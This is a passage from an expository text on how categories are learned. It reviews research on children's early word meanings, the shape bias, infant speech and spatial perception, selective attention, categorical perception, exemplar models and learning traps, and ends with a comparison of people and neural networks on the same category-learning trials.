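When a toddler hears someone call a red rubber ball a "ball", she has to work out what else the word applies to. It could mean anything red, anything round or anything that people throw. At least two purposes might guide her. She wants to play with the ball, and she wants people to understand her when she asks for it. A category that serves one of these purposes may not serve the other, so the relevance-first view's predictions are less clear for a child than for a pigeon that only wants food.

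### Use or appearance

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what children's first words mean to them. Katherine Nelson thought the meanings came mainly from what things do and what people do with them, while Eve Clark thought they came from how things look.

Nelson was partly answering Jean Piaget, who believed that children have no representational thought until the end of their second year, and so use their first words before they have concepts. In *Concept, Word and Meaning in Brief Historical Context*, Nelson (2008) described the alternative she had proposed in 1974. Babies take part in events long before they speak. A baby who throws and rolls a ball forms a concept with throwing and rolling as its *functional core*, then picks out a visible feature, such as a round shape, that helps her recognise other balls. Nelson's records of early vocabularies seemed to support this, since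 children first learned the names of things they could operate or that moved and changed.

Clark relied on diaries in which parents had recorded their children's speech. Young children often overextend words, applying them to more things than adults do. A child may call a horse "doggie". In 1973, Clark reported that many overextensions reflected similarities in form or other visible features, and she proposed that children base their first meanings on such features.

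Nelson's theory is a relevance-first account of early concepts. Clark's is closer to the structure-first view, although a child could group things by one striking feature without noticing that it tends to occur with others.

The diaries could not settle the dispute, partly because the forms of ordinary objects go closely with their functions, as Gentner (1978) pointed out in *A Study of Early Word Meaning Using Artificial Objects*. Things that people build to float look a lot like boats, so a child who calls a canoe a "boat" could be going by its shape or its use. In the same way, a forager and a dyer would sort the berries in the clustered wood almost identically. Nelson's theory also allowed for mistakes based on appearance, since a child whose concept has a functional core still uses visible features to recognise new examples. If she points at the moon and says "ball", she may be treating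 its roundness as a sign that she could throw it.

### A machine that gave jellybeans

To separate form from function, Gentner built three machines, each with a lever.

| Machine | Appearance | What the lever did |
|---|---|---|
| "Jiggy" | Blue and yellow box with an orange face | Moved the eyes and nose up and down |
| "Zimbo" | Clear globe of jellybeans on a red base | Released two or three jellybeans |
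| Test machine | Almost exactly like the jiggy | Released jellybeans |

Fifty-seven people took part, from children aged two and a half to adults. The children first met the jiggy in a waiting room, where everyone treated it as an ordinary toy. In another room they found the zimbo, learned its name and asked to play with it again and again. Finally, the experimenter uncovered the test machine and asked each child to make it work before asking what it was, so the children knew both how it looked and what it did when they named it. Adults and some older children often called the machine something like a "jiggy-zimbo", and Gentner then asked them to choose one of the two names.

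When shown an object that looked like a "jiggy" but worked like a "zimbo", children between two and a half and five mostly called it a jiggy, going by its form. Older children mostly called it a zimbo, and the oldest participants went back to form. Each of the four age groups had only about seven people of each sex, so the older children's switch to "zimbo" is less certain than the result for the youngest.

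That result is a problem for Nelson's theory, because the youngest children cared a great deal about the jellybeans. They learned "zimbo" faster than "jiggy", and they said it more often because they kept asking for the machine. Both their interest and their practice should have led them to call the new machine a zimbo. Gentner concluded that function influences which names children learn first, while form and other perceptual information determine what children think those names mean. This would explain why Nelson found so many names for useful and moving things in early vocabularies and Clark found so many mistakes based on appearance.

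Tomikawa and Dodd found a similar result with nine objects that combined three forms with three functions. Two- and three-year-olds readily learned names for sets of objects that looked alike, but not for sets of objects that had the same function.

Nelson could reply that Gentner's youngest children had already learned that form is a good guide to function, and that even younger children would have relied on function. Gentner thought this unlikely because the youngest children she tested relied on form the most. Children's preference would have had to switch with age from function to form, back to function, and then to form again.

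Gentner suggested that children base meanings on the kinds of information they understand best. A two-year-old understands shapes but has little idea how a machine works. When children begin to understand mechanisms, they may rely on function even more than adults do. Girls in the experiment relied on function less than boys did, which Gentner attributed to the girls' having less experience with such devices. She predicted that girls would switch to function before boys for things the girls knew more about, but this experiment did not test that. If Gentner is right, a difference can matter to children without affecting how they categorize things, because they do not yet understand it well enough to use it.

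Nelson had also tried to test her theory directly, in experiments with William Kessen and Jane Platt. These contrasted shape and colour with movement, sound and handling in infants of 8 to 12 months. In 2008, Nelson called the results encouraging but "far from definitive". They were incomplete, partly because the statistical analysis was inadequate, and she published only one of the experiments. She also said that many readers had wrongly taken her to deny that appearance matters, although she accepted that some of her arguments had invited this. Her original model included both function and appearance. But if function is the core of a concept and appearance guides the use of the word, the name a child chooses is weak evidence about the core.

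### Learning to attend to shape

In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children and adults an unfamiliar object and gave it an invented name, such as "dax". They asked which other objects were daxes. Two- and three-year-olds tended to choose objects of the same shape, even when these differed greatly from the first one in size or texture. This tendency to extend names by shape is called the *shape bias*. When the experimenters asked for a match without using a name, young children relied less on shape.

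The children saw the same kinds of object in both tasks, so the objects' structure does not explain why shape counted for more when there was a name. The children seem to have weighted features differently for naming than for matching, much as the forager and the dyer do with the same berries. But the experiment did not establish how the children came to associate names with shape.

In a 2002 study, Smith, Jones, Landau and two colleagues tried to teach toddlers this association. The toddlers were 17 months old at the start, an age at which children do not yet reliably extend new names by shape. Once a week for seven weeks, they played with objects from four invented categories while an experimenter named the objects. Objects with the same name had the same shape but differed in features such as colour and material. Afterwards, the toddlers extended names by shape even when both the name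 and the object were new to them. Outside the laboratory, they also learned object names faster than toddlers without the training.

The experimenters had not taught the toddlers those everyday words, so the training must have changed how they learned. Similarly, the pigeons learned a new task more easily when colour or orientation remained relevant. Attending to shape helps a child who wants to use words as adults do, because many early nouns each refer to things with similar shapes. However, the groups were small, and the researchers relied on parents to report which words their children knew.

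The mechanism is also uncertain. If a name directs attention to what members of a category have in common, children should look more at those features when they hear it. *Effects of Linguistic Labels on Visual Attention in Children and Young Adults* describes mixed evidence for this. In some eye-tracking studies, shared names led infants or children to look at common features, but in others they preferred the features that changed.

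The shape bias is compatible with both views. Toddlers can learn to rely on shape because it helps them use names, but it helps only because things that adults call by the same name often have similar shapes.

### Knowing what a thing is for

Deborah Kemler Nelson and her colleagues thought that Gentner and other researchers had underestimated function. An analog grandfather clock and a digital travel alarm look very different, but both are clocks because their makers designed them to show the time. That purpose also explains why they have their parts. Kemler Nelson, O'Neil and Asher (2008), in *A Mutually Facilitative Relationship Between Learning Names and Learning Concepts*, argued that many earlier experiments used objects whose parts had no such connection to their function. In Gentner's test machine, for instance, the face on the box had nothing to do with how the machine gave out jellybeans.

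In several studies, four-year-olds extended an object's name to other things with the same function, even when appearance suggested a different answer. They did this when the function plausibly explained the object's structure.

Children also think of function when they invent names. Kemler Nelson, Herron and Holt (2003), in *The Sources Of Young Children's Name Innovations For Novel Artifacts*, ran two experiments with 12 and 36 four-year-olds. Those who knew what an unfamiliar object was for made up more names based on its function than on its appearance, even when the experimenters also described its parts and visible properties. The children invented many names based on appearance only when they did not know the function.

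In the 2008 study, Kemler Nelson and colleagues tested whether knowing an object's function helps children remember its name. They taught 32 children, averaging four years and five months old, the names of four unfamiliar objects. One was a "luz", which drew circles on paper. Half the children learned what each object did and tried it out. The other half fitted each object onto a matching shape on a board and heard a fact about it, such as that the experimenter had found it in a closet. Both groups handled each object for about three minutes and heard its name 14 times.

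After a short story, the children who knew the functions could say an average of 1.44 of the four names, compared with 0.69 for the others. The two groups recognised the names about equally well when they only had to point to the right object. But among three-year-olds who took the same test, 12 of the 16 who knew the functions recognised all four names, compared with 5 of the 16 who did not know the functions.

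The experimenter reminded each child of the function or the irrelevant fact before asking for the name, so function may have helped partly because it was a better reminder. Still, many children clearly wanted to know the function. Six of the 16 four-year-olds who had heard only the irrelevant facts asked or guessed what the objects were for, while nobody in the other group asked about the objects. In a second experiment, four-year-olds were more likely to try to find out an object's function after hearing its name than after hearing an irrelevant fact about it.

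The children who relied on form in Gentner's study included four-year-olds, so a difference in age does not fully explain why the findings conflict. Her own explanation, that children may include function in a word's meaning once they understand how it relates to the object, fits both sets of results. Kemler Nelson and colleagues also limit their claim almost entirely to artefacts, things that people make for a purpose. They point out that some of the early evidence against Katherine Nelson came from names for natural kinds, which are less likely to have a function at their core. This supports Medin and colleagues' suggestion that purposes may matter more to some categories than to others.

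### Speech sounds that a language does not use

A child learning words also has to learn which differences in sound matter. English speakers need to hear the difference between "rake" and "lake", but many languages do not use that contrast. Hespos and Spelke (2004) explain in *Conceptual precursors to language* that infants are at first sensitive to most of the sound distinctions found in any language. Over the first year, they become less sensitive to distinctions their own language does not use.

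In 1984, Janet Werker and Richard Tees taught infants to turn their heads when a repeated sound changed. Two of the sounds were Hindi consonants that resemble an English "t", one made with the tongue touching the teeth and the other with the tongue curled back. Most infants from English-speaking families noticed the change between these two sounds at six to eight months, but few did at ten to twelve months. Infants who were learning Hindi could still tell them apart at the end of their first year.

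Infants kept the distinction only if their language used it, which seems to strongly support the relevance-first view. But infants of that age know very few words, so they could hardly have learned that the two Hindi sounds never distinguish one English word from another.

Infants may instead be learning from how often they hear each sound. In 2002, Jessica Maye, Werker and LouAnn Gerken played six- and eight-month-olds a series of sounds that ranged gradually from one consonant to another. Some infants mostly heard sounds near the two ends of the range, while others mostly heard sounds from the middle. After a few minutes, only the first group could tell the two ends apart. The infants received no reward and the sounds had no meanings, so this result is what the structure-first view predicts.

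But frequency is not always enough. In 2003, Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu ran a study in which Mandarin speakers read to and played with nine-month-olds from English-speaking families over 12 sessions. Afterwards, these infants distinguished two Mandarin sounds better than infants who had spent the sessions with English speakers. Recordings of the Mandarin speakers had no such benefit. The infants may have learned more from people because they wanted to interact with them, or they may just have been more alert.

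Adults who do badly with foreign sounds may still be able to hear the difference. Werker and Tees also tested English-speaking adults and found that some practice or a shorter gap between sounds could help them distinguish foreign contrasts. They concluded that experience had changed how people process speech but had not removed their ability to detect the difference. The difficulty is closer to inattention than to inability, although the attention is hard to redirect. Japanese speakers, for example, can improve at distinguishing the English "r" and "l" with weeks of practice, but many still do worse than native speakers.

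### Tight and loose fit

Languages also differ in which spatial relations they mark. English speakers say that a cassette is "in" its case and an apple is "in" a bowl. Korean speakers use *kkita* for things that fit together tightly and *nehta* for putting something loosely in or around something else. *Kkita* covers some relations that English speakers describe with "in", such as the cassette in its case, and some that they describe with "on", such as a ring that fits tightly on a pole.

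Children learn these categories early. In a 1999 experiment by Choi, McDonough and colleagues, 18-month-olds heard a spatial word while watching a pair of scenes. In one pair, the first scene showed someone dropping a ring into a large basket, and the second showed someone pushing a ring tightly onto a pole. Children learning English looked at the basket when they heard "in", and children learning Korean looked at the pole when they heard *kkita*.

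However, infants can tell tight from loose fit before they learn either language. Harvard Gazette (2004) describes an experiment by Hespos and Spelke that relied on babies' tendency to look at something new until they get bored. They repeatedly showed five-month-olds from English-speaking families cylinders that fit either tightly or loosely into containers, then changed the fit. The infants responded to the change, so they had noticed a difference that English does not require speakers to mark.

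McDonough, Choi and Mandler (2003), in *Understanding spatial relations*, compared infants with adults. Each participant watched six films of either tight or loose containment. The objects varied widely in shape, colour, size and texture, so that participants could not rely on those features. Participants then watched two pairs of films, with the familiar relation on one screen and the other relation on a second. Looking longer at one relation would indicate that the participant had distinguished them.

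The adults also watched an experimenter demonstrate four relations with objects, three of one kind and one of the other. They then had to pick the odd one out.

| Participants | Longer looking in the films | Correct odd one out | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 infants from English-speaking homes, 9 to 14 months | Familiar relation | Not tested | – |
| 12 infants from Korean-speaking homes, 9 to 14 months | Familiar relation | Not tested | – |
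| 32 English-speaking adults | No preference | 12 | 8 |
| 20 Korean-speaking adults | Familiar relation | 16 | 5 |

McDonough and colleagues suggested that infants looked at the familiar relation because they were still working out what the films had in common. That explanation fits the Korean-speaking adults less well, since they had the same preference even though they found the distinction easy. But a consistent preference for either relation shows that people could tell the two apart.

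Most of the English-speaking adults chose the odd one out by colour, material or some other property of the objects. The Korean speakers never did this, and even their mistakes involved a different spatial relation. The groups may have differed in other ways, though, and the English speakers were asked which display did not belong with the others, while the Korean speakers were asked which was different.

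The English speakers could very probably still distinguish tight from loose fit. Seven of the 12 who answered correctly explained their choice in those terms. Nobody had told the adults to consider fit, so a wrong answer shows only that they had not thought of using it. McDonough and colleagues concluded only that the relation becomes "less salient" if a language does not systematically mark it.

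A related experiment supports this interpretation. Another 32 English speakers had to distinguish tight containment from loose support, a distinction English marks with "in" and "on". Twenty-five picked the odd one out, and all of them explained their choice in terms of containment or support. None mentioned tightness, although it would have led to the same answer.

McDonough and colleagues also saw signs that infants from English-speaking homes become less sensitive to fit with age. The share who looked longer at the familiar relation fell from 88% at nine months to 75% at eleven months and 63% at fourteen months. But there were only eight infants at each age, so these percentages represent seven, six and five infants, and a difference of two is too small to establish a decline.

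English speakers probably find it easier to recover the distinction between tight and loose fit than one between Hindi consonants because they still need to distinguish tight and loose fit for other purposes. Anyone who puts a lid on a jar has to notice whether it fits, but an English speaker who never hears Hindi has little reason to notice where someone's tongue touches when they pronounce a "t". This is consistent with the idea that people keep a distinction as long as any of their goals depends on it.

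### What young children notice and adults miss

If people learn to ignore irrelevant differences, young children might notice some that adults miss. Plebanek and Sloutsky (2017), in *Costs of Selective Attention*, tested this with 34 children aged four or five and 35 adults. In the first experiment, participants saw two overlapping shapes, one red and one green, and had to attend to one colour. The shapes disappeared briefly, and then participants said whether anything had changed.

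In the second experiment, the same people searched drawings of imaginary creatures for a feature, such as an X on the body where other creatures had an O. They heard nothing about the other features, such as whether the tail ended in a lightning bolt or a fluffy ball. A later test measured what they remembered.

| Test | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a change in the relevant shape | 86% | 94% |
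| Noticed a change in the irrelevant shape | 77% | 63% |
| Memory accuracy for irrelevant features of creatures | 72% | 59% |

If the children had simply been readier to report any change, they should have been more likely than adults to report changes in the relevant shape too, and they were not. Both groups noticed more changes in the relevant shape than in the irrelevant one, but the difference was 31 percentage points for adults and only nine for children. In this task, the weak form of the relevance-first view describes the adults better than the children.

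Adults could still see the other shape. Sloutsky said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Children Notice Information That Adults Miss* that adults would notice and remember the ignored information well if told to attend to everything. He added that spreading their attention lets young children learn more in unfamiliar settings. A child who does not yet know which differences will be useful has good reason not to ignore too many of them.

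Young children may use the same strategy when they learn categories. *The Development of Selective Attention in Children's Emotion Reasoning* describes an experiment in which Deng and Sloutsky asked four-year-olds, seven-year-olds and adults to classify two species of alien. One feature always identified the species and the others were only moderately reliable, so people could succeed by attending to the one perfect feature or by combining several others. The article uses it to illustrate how people increasingly focus on the most informative cue as they grow up.

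Children may also remember information better than adults after it has stopped being useful, as the title of *Children exhibit superior memory for attended but outdated information compared to adults* indicates. This would be a different effect from noticing more in the first place, since both groups had attended to the information.

But children sometimes notice less than adults. In *I can see clearly now*, participants performed a visual task during which an unexpected item appeared. In the easier version, 15 of 16 adults noticed the item, but only 6 of 20 children aged seven or eight did. These children were older than Plebanek and Sloutsky's and had no reason to expect the extra item, whereas the participants in the 2017 experiment knew they would have to report changes. Young children may spread their attention over the things in front of them without being better than adults at detecting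 something new.

### Names and payoffs

Words are a problem for any view that categories follow reward. The pigeons that sorted photographs pecked keys to get food, and need not have understood the keys as names. A child, however, can say "ball" to tell someone about the ball without wanting anything in return.

In Gentner's study, children said "zimbo" to ask for a machine that gave them jellybeans. If the word had been only a signal for getting jellybeans, they should have used it for the new machine too, just as rats and pigeons group cues that lead to the same outcome. But the youngest children called the new machine a jiggy, although they had just received jellybeans from it.

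Some evidence suggests that infants understand names as more than signals even earlier. Nelson discusses experiments by Fei Xu in which nine-month-olds used names to work out that there were two separate objects. Without names, infants could not do this until 10 to 12 months. Nelson thinks the names helped because the infants understood that the speaker intended to refer to the objects. She argues that a name can then stabilise a concept that would otherwise shift from one use to the next.

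A defender of the relevance-first view can reply that children need people to understand them, and that this need is itself a criterion of relevance. Roger Brown's "usual utility" was a standard of this kind. If adults name most objects by shape, a child who groups objects by shape will communicate better than one who groups together whatever gives her jellybeans. The toddlers trained on shape-based names provide some independent support, because their attention to shape seems to have helped them learn other words. But the reply also means that no one can predict a child's categories just from what she wants to eat or play with. The relevance-first view has to take into account how the people around her already use words.

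### Categories before use

Infants also form categories before they have any apparent use for them. The five-month-olds who distinguished tight from loose fit could not speak and had little experience putting things into containers. In *What is moving where?*, Choi and Park (2024) studied how 38 eight-month-olds form a category by watching. The infants saw four events in which one object came to rest on another, such as a block on a box. The researchers then compared how the infants looked at new examples of support and examples of containment. In such experiments, infants learn without names, rewards or a chance to handle the objects.

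This is strong evidence against the claim that learners acquire only the distinctions they need for their current purposes. But infants may not pick up every regularity equally well. When an object goes into a container, for example, they attend more to its width than to its height. *Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect "core" mechanics* proposes that this is because width, unlike height, determines whether the object will fit through the opening.

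Adults have the same bias. In one experiment, they watched rectangles move in and out of containers or behind screens, and tried to detect small changes in size. They noticed changes in width more easily than changes in height when the rectangles went into containers, but not when the rectangles went behind screens. Most never realised that there were two kinds of event, so they had probably not chosen to attend to width.

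Width is relevant to what will happen next, even for an infant who has no plans for the object. In *Conceptual precursors to language*, Hespos and Spelke similarly connect sensitivity to fit with an understanding, shared with other animals, of how objects behave. Evolution may therefore have led infants to give more weight to mechanically important differences, much as Quine supposed for similarity in general. This would explain why they distinguish tight from loose fit before they can use the distinction, and why children learning Korean have a head start on the meaning of *kkita*.

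## Laboratory experiments in which adults learn categories

Psychologists have asked adults to sort hundreds of pictures for course credit or a small payment. These experiments examine what happens to a distinction when it starts to matter, and how hard it is to start using a distinction again after learning to ignore it.

### Sorting squares by size or brightness

In *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*, Goldstone (1994) taught people to sort squares that varied in size and brightness. Some people sorted them by size and others by brightness. Everyone then judged whether pairs of squares were the same or different, a task for which the categories were irrelevant. Goldstone scored performance with d′, a measure of how well a person tells different pairs from identical ones, allowing for any general tendency to answer "different".

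Someone who has sorted by size could change in three ways. She could get better at noticing small differences in size anywhere on the scale (acquired distinctiveness). She could get worse at noticing differences in brightness (acquired equivalence). Or she could improve mainly for pairs that straddle the line between "large" and "small", which psychologists call *learned categorical perception*. Goldstone and Hendrickson, in *Categorical perception*, define categorical perception as better discrimination between members of different categories than between members of the same one, when the physical differences are equal.

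Goldstone found clear evidence that people became more sensitive to the dimension they had sorted by, especially near the category boundary. He found only one case in which they became less sensitive to the irrelevant dimension, and it involved *separable* dimensions, such as size and brightness, which people can easily attend to one at a time. He found no such loss with *integral* dimensions, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, which people tend to perceive together.

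Other researchers have replicated the first result more often than the other two. Folstein, Palmeri and Gauthier (2014), in *Perceptual advantage for category-relevant perceptual dimensions*, used invented objects that varied gradually in shape and swept back and forth at different angles. Ten people learned to categorize them by shape and twelve by the angle of motion. All took a same-different test before and after two days of training.

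Both experiments leave open whether the improvement depends on learning categories. To find out, Andrews, de Leeuw and colleagues added a control task in *Distinguishing learned categorical perception from selective attention to a dimension*. One group learned to sort circles filled with dots and lines into two categories, based on the density of either the dots or the lines. The control group judged whether a circle had more or fewer dots (or lines) than a stated number. Because the number varied, they had to attend to one dimension without learning a category. Between these trials, both groups looked for the odd one out among four circles shown together, so they didn't have to remember anything.

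| Experiment | Relevant dimension | Irrelevant dimension | Extra improvement at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstone | Better | Worse in one case | Yes |
| Folstein and colleagues | Better | No reliable change | None found |
| Andrews and colleagues | Better, in both groups | No reliable change | None found |

Folstein and colleagues had enough participants to detect effects as large as Goldstone's, but not small ones. Their review of earlier work found that boundary effects and acquired equivalence had appeared mostly with faces or simple dimensions, and rarely with other complex objects. Andrews and colleagues analysed data from 72 people. The data were more than seven times as likely if category learning had no special effect as they would be if it had one. However, the category group learned only moderately well, answering 68% correctly over the main part of the experiment. An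 earlier meta-analysis by some of the same researchers found that studies in this area generally had low statistical power, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

The result that does replicate fits the weak form of the relevance-first view, though people also seem to improve at distinctions the task doesn't require. A person sorting squares into large and small doesn't need to tell two large squares apart, so if she kept only what the task required, she should get worse at it. Goldstone never found such a loss, and in the experiment by Folstein and colleagues, people improved as much on pairs from the same category as on pairs that crossed the boundary. People seem to learn which dimension matters and then improve along all of it.

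### Perception or judgement

In many studies of learned categorical perception, people judge how alike two things are. Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, trained 96 people to sort line drawings of fish into "Kailfish" and "Limfish". Between one and four features, such as the shape of the tail or a fin, determined the category. Before and after 200 training trials, each person rated how dissimilar the two drawings were in each of the same 80 pairs, on a scale from 1 to 9.

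About 40% of the participants learned the categories. After training, these learners rated fish from different categories as less alike than before, and fish from the same category as more alike. The other participants had the same amount of practice and feedback, but their ratings did not change in this way. Fish from the same category could differ only in irrelevant features, so the learners must have given those differences less weight in their ratings.

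The learners' brain activity also changed, in one case just 80 to 140 milliseconds after a fish appeared. Pérez-Gay and colleagues take this as evidence that learning a category can alter perception. But an early response could also reflect what people were already attending to. The experimenters also did not decide who would learn, so the learners may have looked at the fish differently from the others from the beginning.

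A simpler problem with ratings is that a person who knows two fish are both Kailfish might call them similar for that reason alone. Ashby, Chaloupka and Zeithamova (2023), in *Category bias in similarity ratings*, designed an experiment to isolate this effect. They made nine faces by blending each of three "A" faces with each of three "B" faces, and taught 209 students to sort them into families named Miller, Wilson and Davis.

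For about half the students, faces with the same "A" parent belonged to one family. Two Millers therefore looked alike, but so did a Miller and a Wilson with the same "B" parent. After training, these students rated faces that shared an "A" parent about half a point more alike, on a six-point scale, than faces that shared a "B" parent. There was no such difference before training.

For the other students, members of a family never shared a parent. A shared surname had no detectable effect on these students' ratings, which suggests that a surname alone is not enough to raise them. These categories were much harder to learn, with an average of 44% correct compared with 67% for the other categories (guessing would give 33%). Ashby and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 35 students who had learned them well, and found no effect there either.

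The result makes it unlikely that the students just counted the surname as one more similarity, but it doesn't prove that the faces looked different to them. Goodman argued that anyone who compares two things has to decide which respects count, and the students may have given more weight to features that had been useful. Ashby and colleagues also acknowledge that the names probably came to mind faster when family members looked alike, which could have influenced the ratings.

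The pigeons transferred a response from cars to chairs because the two shared a use, so dissimilar things became equivalent in how the birds responded to them. Ashby's students could also put unlike faces in one family without coming to think that they looked alike. A purpose can change how much weight people give to features that things already share, but there is little evidence that it can make things seem alike when they share no features.

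### Similarity with adjustable weights

Exemplar models describe this kind of weighting mathematically. They assume that people remember individual examples and classify a new thing by its similarity to them. In Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, the distance between two things *i* and *j* is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *w*ₘ |*x*ᵢₘ − *x*ⱼₘ|

Here *x*ᵢₘ is the value of *i* on dimension *m*, and *w*ₘ is the attention a person gives to that dimension. The weights add up to one. Similarity falls as distance grows:

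*s*(*i*, *j*) = *e*^(−*c* · *d*(*i*, *j*))

The number *c* determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The probability of putting item *i* in a category is its total similarity to the remembered members of that category, divided by its total similarity to all the remembered examples.

Suppose a forager remembers just two berries from the mixed wood. A red, rough one made her ill, and a yellow, smooth one was good. She now finds a berry that is red and smooth. It differs from the bad berry only in skin and from the good berry only in colour. If any difference counts as 1 and *c* is 3, the model predicts the following:

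| Weight on colour | Weight on skin | Similarity to the bad berry | Similarity to the good berry | Chance of treating it as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 92% |

Her memories and the new berry are the same in every row. Moving weight from colour to skin is enough to switch the berry from one group to the other.

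John Kruschke's ALCOVE, a 1992 neural network model, uses the same kind of similarity and learns the weights from mistakes. If the forager begins with most of the weight on colour, she will expect the red, smooth berry to be bad. When it turns out to be good, the model reduces the weight on colour, which makes the new berry more similar to the good one she remembers. It also increases the weight on skin, which makes the new berry less similar to the bad one. The criterion of relevance, here a berry's taste, thus gradually changes which berries she finds similar.

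Weights like these explain why people improve along a whole dimension, since *w*ₘ multiplies every difference on it equally, but they cannot explain an extra improvement at the boundary without another mechanism. Because Nosofsky's weights sum to one, a gain on one dimension requires a loss on another. This trade-off fits Goldstone's one case of acquired equivalence better than the later failures to find any, although people may spread their attention again when a same-different test requires it.

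In *Observed attention allocation processes in category learning*, Matsuka and Corter tested more directly whether people allocate attention as these models assume. Features stayed hidden until a participant uncovered them on a computer screen, so the researchers could record what each person looked at and for how long. People generally spent more time on the useful dimensions, but some looked at different features for different categories, which a single set of weights cannot capture.

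In another experiment, two dimensions each predicted the category perfectly, as colour and skin would in the clustered wood if it had no rare berries. Most people concentrated on one and neglected the other, as Reynolds's pigeons had done. Matsuka and Corter regard this as sensible, because checking the second feature takes effort and adds no information. Like blocking in animals, this result is a problem for a simple structure-first view.

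People seem to narrow their attention late in learning. Matsuka and Corter describe an eye-tracking study by Bob Rehder and Aaron Hoffman in which most learners looked at every dimension at first. They began looking only at the relevant ones at about the time they stopped making mistakes, or soon after. People therefore have some chance to learn about a dimension before they start to ignore it.

### When the relevant dimension changes

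Like pigeons, people find a new task easier when they can keep using the same dimension. In the first task in Kruschke's (1996) *Dimensional Relevance Shifts in Category Learning*, two dimensions together determined the category, though neither predicted it alone, and a third was irrelevant. When a single dimension was then enough to determine the category, people learned faster if it had been one of the relevant pair. George and Pearce's view of acquired distinctiveness predicts this result.

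People can also learn to attend to different things in different settings. In one experiment, students learned to categorise pairs of words, such as "raccoon" and "handsaw". The animal determined the category when the screen was red and the tool determined it when the screen was green, or the other way round. The students then learned about new pairs in which the animal and the tool were equally informative. In later tests where the two words indicated different categories, the students favoured the kind of word that had been relevant on that background. The effect was small, equivalent to choosing by the previously relevant word about 57% of the time.

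How people learn categories may affect what they lose by ignoring a feature. In *The Costs of Supervised Classification*, Hoffman and Rehder (2010) had some people name the category of each item they saw, and told others the category and had them fill in a missing feature. People who only have to name a category need only the features that distinguish it from the alternatives, whereas people who may have to supply any feature need to know what the category's members are generally like.

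Both groups then had to make distinctions they had not been trained to make, and those who had learned by naming categories did worse. Their eye movements suggested two reasons. They had looked at fewer features during training, so they had learned less about the others. They were also slow to look at those other features once they became relevant, which psychologists call *learned inattention*. Telling them where to look could help with the inattention, but they would still have to learn about the features they had missed.

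People who have learned to ignore a feature may keep ignoring it long after it becomes useful. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people first learned that colour was irrelevant to a visual judgement. Colour later predicted the right answer perfectly, yet some people went through hundreds of trials without noticing. They could do the task without colour, however, so they had no mistakes to prompt them to look for something new.

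When a new task requires a different category, people can usually learn it. Cosejo, Oesterreich and Ohlsson, in *Re-Categorization*, taught students a "misconception" category and then required them to learn another in its place. The students learned both. Someone who has learned to ignore a distinction may therefore still be able to see it, and may mainly need a reason to look for it.

### Distinctions that people never discover

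A forager may also never find out that a distinction matters. Suppose that in a third wood only berries that are both yellow and rough make people ill, and that the four combinations of colour and skin are equally common. Eating a good berry is worth one unit to her, eating a bad one is worth minus three, and leaving a berry on the bush is worth zero.

If she eats everything, her average gain is zero. One day a yellow, rough berry makes her ill, and she blames its rough skin. She stops eating rough berries and starts to gain an average of 0.5 per berry. She could get 0.75 if she also ate the red, rough ones, but she will never discover this because she no longer tries any rough berries. Every berry she eats is smooth and good, which seems to confirm her rule.

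Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a stable false belief of this kind a *learning trap*. They showed in computer simulations how selective attention can produce one, then found the same trap in experiments with people. Participants chose whether to approach or avoid items, and two features together determined which items were harmful. Participants who learned the outcome only for items they approached tended to rely on one feature, while those who learned the outcome for every item tended to use both. The trap persisted despite several interventions that should have helped people escape it.

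This is a problem for any version of the relevance-first view that says people learn whatever distinctions would serve their goals. Using colour would have gained the forager a quarter of a unit per berry, and she wanted good berries throughout. But her categories depended on the consequences she had experienced, which her own choices limited. A stronger desire for food would not necessarily help, since it might also make her more reluctant to risk another illness.

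Learners can escape this problem by exploring. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports three studies with a task of this kind, in which preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true pattern better. However, exploring leads to more bad outcomes in the short term.

### People and networks on the same trials

Rubruck and colleagues compared people with artificial neural networks. They asked 207 people to classify drawings of bugs as good or bad. The bugs had three features, each with two forms, which made eight kinds. People could classify six of the kinds correctly from a single feature, such as wing shape. The other two were exceptions, which people could identify only by also considering the other features.

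Each person completed 240 training trials in one of three orders. The exceptions were either mixed in evenly throughout, absent at first and gradually added, or frequent at first and gradually removed. All three orders included the same number of exceptions. For each participant, the researchers also trained a small network on the same sequence of bugs. They then estimated which strategy each learner was following at the end.

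| Order of training | People using the rule and the exceptions | Networks doing so | People using the rule alone | Networks doing so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions added gradually | 65% | 51% | 22% | 19% |
| Exceptions mixed in evenly | 44% | 41% | 30% | 40% |
| Exceptions removed gradually | 19% | 29% | 57% | 58% |

People and networks both tended to learn the simple rule first, and they initially misapplied it to most of the exceptions. Both were most likely to reach the full solution when the exceptions appeared gradually after the rule.

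A second experiment, with 1,027 people, tested whether earlier learning made the exceptions harder to discover. Before the main task, half of the participants sorted other bugs by a single feature. The rest had to combine two features, neither of which was useful alone. When exceptions were mixed in evenly, 42% of the people with single-feature training had learned them by the final block, compared with 51% of those who had learned to combine features. When the exceptions were introduced gradually, the figures were 79% and 73%, so the gradual order more than made up for the disadvantage of single-feature training.

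Because every group had some earlier training, the gap of nine percentage points could mean either that single-feature training taught people to ignore the other features or that the harder task taught them to look for combinations. Reaction times provide some support for the first explanation. Over the course of the single-feature training, people began to slow down more when the relevant feature changed from one bug to the next than when the irrelevant ones did. Among those who then had no gradual introduction to the exceptions, people who had concentrated most on the relevant feature did worse on them.

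In the networks, Rubruck and colleagues could examine the representations themselves. They used the *participation ratio*, which measures how many dimensions a pattern of activity effectively has. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along independent directions, the ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

This measure of dimensionality equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 3 if it is spread equally over three. It averaged 1.09 after single-feature training, which means those networks had kept almost nothing but the useful feature. After training on combinations of features, it averaged 2.93.

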